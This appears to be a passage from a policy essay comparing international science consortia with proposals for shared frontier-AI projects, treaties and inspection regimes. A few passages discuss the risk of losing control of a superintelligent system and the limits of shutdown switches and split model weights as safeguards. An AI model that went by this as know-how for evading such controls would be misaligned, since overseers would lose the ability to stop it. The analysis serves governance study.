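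Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is vaguer: Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement limits how AI is used, which Vaynman and Volpe thought more realistic than limiting who may have it.

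Both governments generally act as if AI may become militarily decisive but is not yet. Uncertainty about who will be ahead could help negotiators, but Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States already led the world in AI.

### Danger to the winner

Katzke and Futerman challenge the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that the first state to build a decisive system would benefit from it. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that states know this, and conclude that racing to build it would then be extremely dangerous for the state that won.

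A nuclear rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. The rival might hold off if it thought it could keep up by stealing the research, but then the leader would have little advantage. A system strong enough to overpower any army would also threaten its own builders if they lost control of it. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive would leave them very little time to learn to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system might be able to ignore their own country's courts and legislature.

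Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs, with their numbers arranged to match their description.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the rival does.

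The payoffs also determine how much trust a state needs. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with imperfect inspections.

The result is sensitive to the 2 in the bottom row, the value of racing against a rival that holds back. If this value is w, a state holds back only if p is above 1/(11 − w). When w is 9, the state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. When w is above 10, it races even if it is certain its rival won't, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on governments believing that a lone victory would be worse for them than mutual restraint.

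Even a government that takes the danger seriously may race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. To change its mind, it would need assurance that the chance of China building the system was below 10%.

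Washington shows little sign of seeing the danger this way. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that some parts needed careful management. The two countries' agreement to report incidents suggests they share some fear of accidents, but a government can want a warning system without thinking that winning the race would be a disaster.

### Joint limits or a joint laboratory

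Katzke and Futerman use their argument to support a treaty against building superintelligence. The argument is much weaker as a case for building it jointly. Members of a joint laboratory would still risk losing control of the system, though they might work more slowly and carefully than rivals in a race. Whoever ran the laboratory would hold the power that Katzke and Futerman fear a nation would hold. And if the project broke up, its members would leave knowing more about how to build the system alone.

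A joint laboratory would reduce the risk of war only if the rivals belonged to it. China would see a superintelligence project run by the Five Eyes much as it would see an American one, and would have the same reason to attack it. The argument from shared danger therefore gives the least support to a consortium of allies, which would be the easiest kind to set up.

If frontier AI is militarily decisive, that could support creating a laboratory that includes the main rivals, in addition to limits on AI development. States might agree to stop all other projects but worry that someone would eventually cheat, and decide that one slow, closely watched project was the safest way to stay ahead of a cheater. Hausenloy and colleagues propose roughly this combination. But most of the protection would come from the ban on other projects, which would have to be in place first.

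Limits would also be difficult to enforce. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but think superintelligence is an exception. They argue that a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could detect, and that no army or industry would depend on superintelligence until the project succeeded. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

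Mythos Preview and Astra, the models behind the cyber results, are general-purpose models from commercial companies, and neither needed a separate weapons programme. If superintelligence arrived the same way, inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from the next version of an ordinary product. A treaty would then have to restrict commercial development too, but Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it.

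## Which rules of the consortia would carry over to AI

People who cite the consortia often reply that they are using CERN or Intelsat as a source of rules for a project that governments might set up for other reasons, not predicting that states will share frontier AI. The most thorough example is William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill wants a worked-out plan ready in case political opinion suddenly shifts, and he admits that its details are almost certainly wrong.

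The reply is partly right, since copying a voting formula does not require a representative sample of consortia. But every rule relies on circumstances, and one that worked because members had little to fear from each other may fail when they have a lot to fear. The difference in military value between frontier AI and the consortia's technologies can therefore weaken the case for copying their rules, as well as forecasts based on their success, though it need not affect every rule equally.

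### CERN's open results and its ban on military work

CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. This lets small members benefit from experiments they could never run themselves, and it gives outsiders little reason to suspect secret weapons work. Members lose almost nothing by publishing, because results such as the mass of a particle have no military use. But publishing an AI model that gave its owners a decisive advantage would make it available to every rival, including those that had paid nothing.

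CERN's rule could still apply to part of the work. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory that would publish its safer models and license the weights of riskier ones (the numbers that make up a trained model) to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell access to them, which would leave little of CERN's rule in place. Even safety research would need some care, since the Centre notes that advances in cybersecurity can also help attackers.

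CERN's ban on military work reassured neutral members such as Sweden and Switzerland. The ban applies only to the laboratory, so members can use the published results as they like. That gap is harmless in particle physics. But outsiders can't easily tell civilian from military uses of AI, and an AI laboratory could obey the same ban while its members gave its models to their armed forces.

The ban would be more effective if the project ran the models itself and checked what members did with them. Forethought suggests that AI might eventually make such monitoring reliable. But a single copy outside the monitored system would be enough to evade the ban, and a government that thought a model could decide a war would have a strong motive to get one.

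### ITER's contributions in kind and shared inventions

ITER's members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor. Each government can spend most of its contribution at home, and its firms learn to make difficult components. Six of the seven members, for example, made superconducting strand for the reactor's largest magnets. This requires patience, because parts from many countries have to arrive on time and fit together. Intelsat was stricter, awarding members' firms contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

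Contributions in kind might suit AI better than they suit fusion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that American allies could supply chips and chipmaking equipment, researchers from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. A country that supplies chipmaking machines keeps its own know-how and learns little about training a model, so the leading state gives away less than it would by designing everything jointly with its partners. The supplier can also withhold its contribution if the leading state breaks its promises.

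This rule could therefore work even for a decisive technology, but only while the leader needs new deliveries. Forethought points out that the United States could stop depending on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

ITER's rule on inventions would be much harder to carry over to AI. Members license inventions from the joint work to each other free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, with separate terms for commercial use. If the technology were decisive, such a licence would enable each partner to continue alone. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the project would instead own the models and all its other intellectual property, and members would receive profits and votes. This is closer to the later practice of Urenco's owners, who supplied centrifuges that customers could run but not copy.

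### Intelsat's votes

Intelsat allocated votes by each member's expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But cutting 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, not 50.5%, so the American share probably began closer to 61%.

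Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. For decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the additional votes needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it if the other three sided with the Americans. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

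Intelsat's weighted voting relied on the United States accepting the result when it failed to get enough support. It had good reason to accept, since it needed other countries to allow ground stations and had created Intelsat partly to win goodwill. Losing an argument over a contract also did it little harm. The leader of a project with a decisive technology could lose far more by obeying a vote, and might be able to ignore the result if it controlled the data centres. Weighted voting would still be a sensible way to settle budgets and contracts, but the other members would need some physical means of enforcing a vote on whether to deploy a decisive model.

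### A small founding group and interim agreements

Within a month of the 1962 law that created COMSAT, American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the Intelsat negotiations. They expected developing countries to demand one vote each, and feared that the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay. But they insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The founders signed the interim agreements two years after the law passed.

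Countries left out of these talks lost little by waiting, since they could join later and use the same satellites. An AI project would also be quicker to negotiate among a small group, and probably easier to keep secret. But if states outside the group thought the founders were building something that could be used to coerce them, they might start a rival project or try to steal the founders' work instead of waiting for an invitation.

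Intelsat's founders also saved time by postponing some disagreements. The United States got control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and in return promised a later settlement in which every party would help make policy. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, but the United States eventually gave up its majority. The definitive agreements capped its vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

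This bargain is harder to trust if the technology strengthens its leading owner. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make it if American dominance in AI were growing. MacAskill's draft treaty still includes an interim period, and would require a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI gave one country a decisive advantage, that country might no longer need the other members by the time they renegotiated. The other members would be safer if the later terms were fixed in advance or renegotiated before AGI arrived, but either would take up some of the time that interim agreements are meant to save.

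### Three designs

The three most detailed proposals borrow different rules and would put different countries in charge.

| | Centre for Future Generations | Forethought, 2026 | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | ARPA, with some features of CERN | Intelsat | F-35 fighter programme |
| Core members | EU and other European Economic Area states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | US, its democratic allies and leading companies |
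| Who decides | Member governments, with votes partly weighted by investment | US on most matters; major decisions need wider support | US, after consulting the others |
| Location of sensitive work | One secure central site | Data centres split equally between the US and other founders | US |

The Centre for Future Generations' proposal for a "CERN for AI" would keep less of CERN than its name suggests. A legal comparison the Centre commissioned recommended a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU public-private partnership, over CERN's form of organisation. Partner institutions across Europe would do the less sensitive research. In-house teams would do the research with military uses and share it only with full members.

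Members would give up little under this design, because none of them has a clear lead in frontier AI. Secrecy would be harder to maintain. If every eligible country joined, there would be 33 full members, and a leak from one could expose the work of all. The Centre suggests agreeing in advance on levels of AI capability that would trigger stricter vetting, and expelling countries that pass on technology without permission. But an expelled country would keep whatever it had already learned, as China did when Soviet help ended.

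Forethought's 2026 plan would give the United States 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the project's limits on AI training, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (at least six of the nine).

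Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, giving it a two-thirds majority by itself. The second condition, in the main text of the plan, would still require it to win the support of five other founders. The draft treaty omits that condition, so under the treaty the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

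MacAskill would supplement votes with technical safeguards. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if this proved technically feasible, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches to shut down the data centres. These measures address the right problem, but splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one in daily use, because a computer has to unlock a model to run it. The United States could also try to disable the switches on its own territory. The other founders could then shut down the data centres on theirs, but the United States would still have half the project's computing power.

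MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if American leaders expect AI to improve explosively. Allies would then have more reason to insist on joining, and their threats to withhold chipmaking equipment, or to supply China instead, would be more credible. This partly reverses the objection, since believing that AI is decisive could help produce a consortium. But the same belief would give the United States more reason to keep control, so the result would depend on how badly it needed its allies' equipment.

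Belfield largely agrees with the critics about precedents. He calls CERN, ITER and the International Space Station poor guides because they are scientific projects with few military uses, and he considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, and its allies are divided into three tiers according to how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get aircraft.

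The F-35 programme is a better match for a technology with military value. It also shows how much power the leading country keeps. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from it, though Turkey made parts for the aircraft, after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system. In Belfield's AI project, allies would probably have no formal vote, but they could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The threat to leave would be strongest while the project was being built and much weaker once the United States had a finished model. Britain was in a similar position after the war, when the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets.

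Belfield keeps one feature of CERN, which built a series of increasingly expensive accelerators instead of paying for the largest one at the start. His partnership would begin with a pilot project and build each larger computing cluster only if the previous one had gone well. This rule should carry over easily, because it limits what members can lose before they know whether they can work together. Even so, Belfield ranks an allied project below private and national ones on feasibility, though he ranks it first on five of his seven criteria.

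### Allies inside, rivals outside

All three designs limit membership or access, which partly answers the objection, because allies have less to fear from each other's gains. But Russia and China's membership in ITER is weak evidence that a project limited to allies would work. The closest precedents for such a project are the wartime atomic project, Urenco and the F-35, which have a more mixed record.

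Limiting membership could also worry rivals more. MacAskill wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because he thinks a large lead would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments. China would have no guarantee that they would use the lead to slow down.

MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved, so China would have to give up independent work at the frontier in return for a minority stake. Even if it bought all the equity on sale, it would have far fewer than the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision.

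Countries that did not join but accepted the same limit would get cheap, restricted access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The promise would matter most to a rival but is also the hardest part of the offer to enforce.

Belfield would keep rivals out of the project but show them some evidence about it, such as edited safety test results. He argues that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States would find it hard to plan one secretly with so many partners involved. That seems plausible, but it would do little to reassure a rival that mainly fears falling behind, especially since Belfield's plan would continue to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

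### Selling shares in AI companies

Other countries could get a stake in AI without a consortium. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

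Bostrom prefers a company with shareholders in many countries to a copy of CERN or Intelsat because it relies on company law and property rights, which courts and investors already understand, and it could begin without a new treaty. He also doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep secrets. If influential people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose any attempt to seize the company.

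Bostrom concedes that the host government might seize the project or tax away its profits, particularly if AI became vital to national security. To guard against this, he suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and remote switches that foreign governments could use only if enough of them agreed. Like MacAskill's safeguards, these would have to restrain a government with physical control over much of the project.

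The host might also ban exports of the best models. Bostrom therefore expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects even if they own shares, though perhaps with less urgency than if they had no stake. His model works well for the commercial side of AI, because investors can divide profits in almost any proportion. It does much less about coercion, because a government that feared an American AI system would not feel much safer if it received dividends from it.

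People in poor countries could buy few shares. Bostrom replies that an American government project would be even more unequal, because it would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument against nationalisation, but a weaker one against an international project that reserved a share for every country, as MacAskill's would.

### Red lines and inspectors

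Other critics of a CERN for AI would replace the joint laboratory with an inspection agency like the IAEA and a set of red lines, which are kinds or uses of AI that nobody may pursue. They want the political agreement first because it gives technical experts a reason to work out the details. The EU, for example, passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold.

This approach avoids most of the problems with joint ownership because no state would have to share its models, and rivals have a better record of agreeing on limits. Belfield finds another reason for optimism in advanced chipmaking, where many steps depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each internationally controlled nuclear good with civilian uses has six to 59 manufacturers. He would set up an inspection agency alongside his allied project and allow chip exports only to countries whose AI regulation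 the agency had certified.

The nuclear precedent doesn't fit the proposed order very well. By Belfield's dates, the IAEA came 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement it now helps to enforce. The treaty also requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that inspected everyone except the United States and China would miss the most important AI projects, and those two governments would have the most to hide from inspectors.

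Bostrom objects that an agency of this kind could take years or decades to create, and might then struggle to enforce its rules or keep up with the technology. This is a serious problem if AGI is close, but it isn't a reason to prefer MacAskill's project, which would also need inspectors to check that nobody was training forbidden models elsewhere.

### What each use of a precedent must show

An author who cites Intelsat may be making any of the claims below, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

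| Use of the precedent | What it must show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Possibility | At least one success with a similar technology and similar relations between the partners |
| Forecast | Likelihood | The outcomes of all comparable attempts, including those that failed in negotiation |
| Design template | A workable rule | Reasons to think that the conditions the rule relied on would still hold, or that something could replace them |
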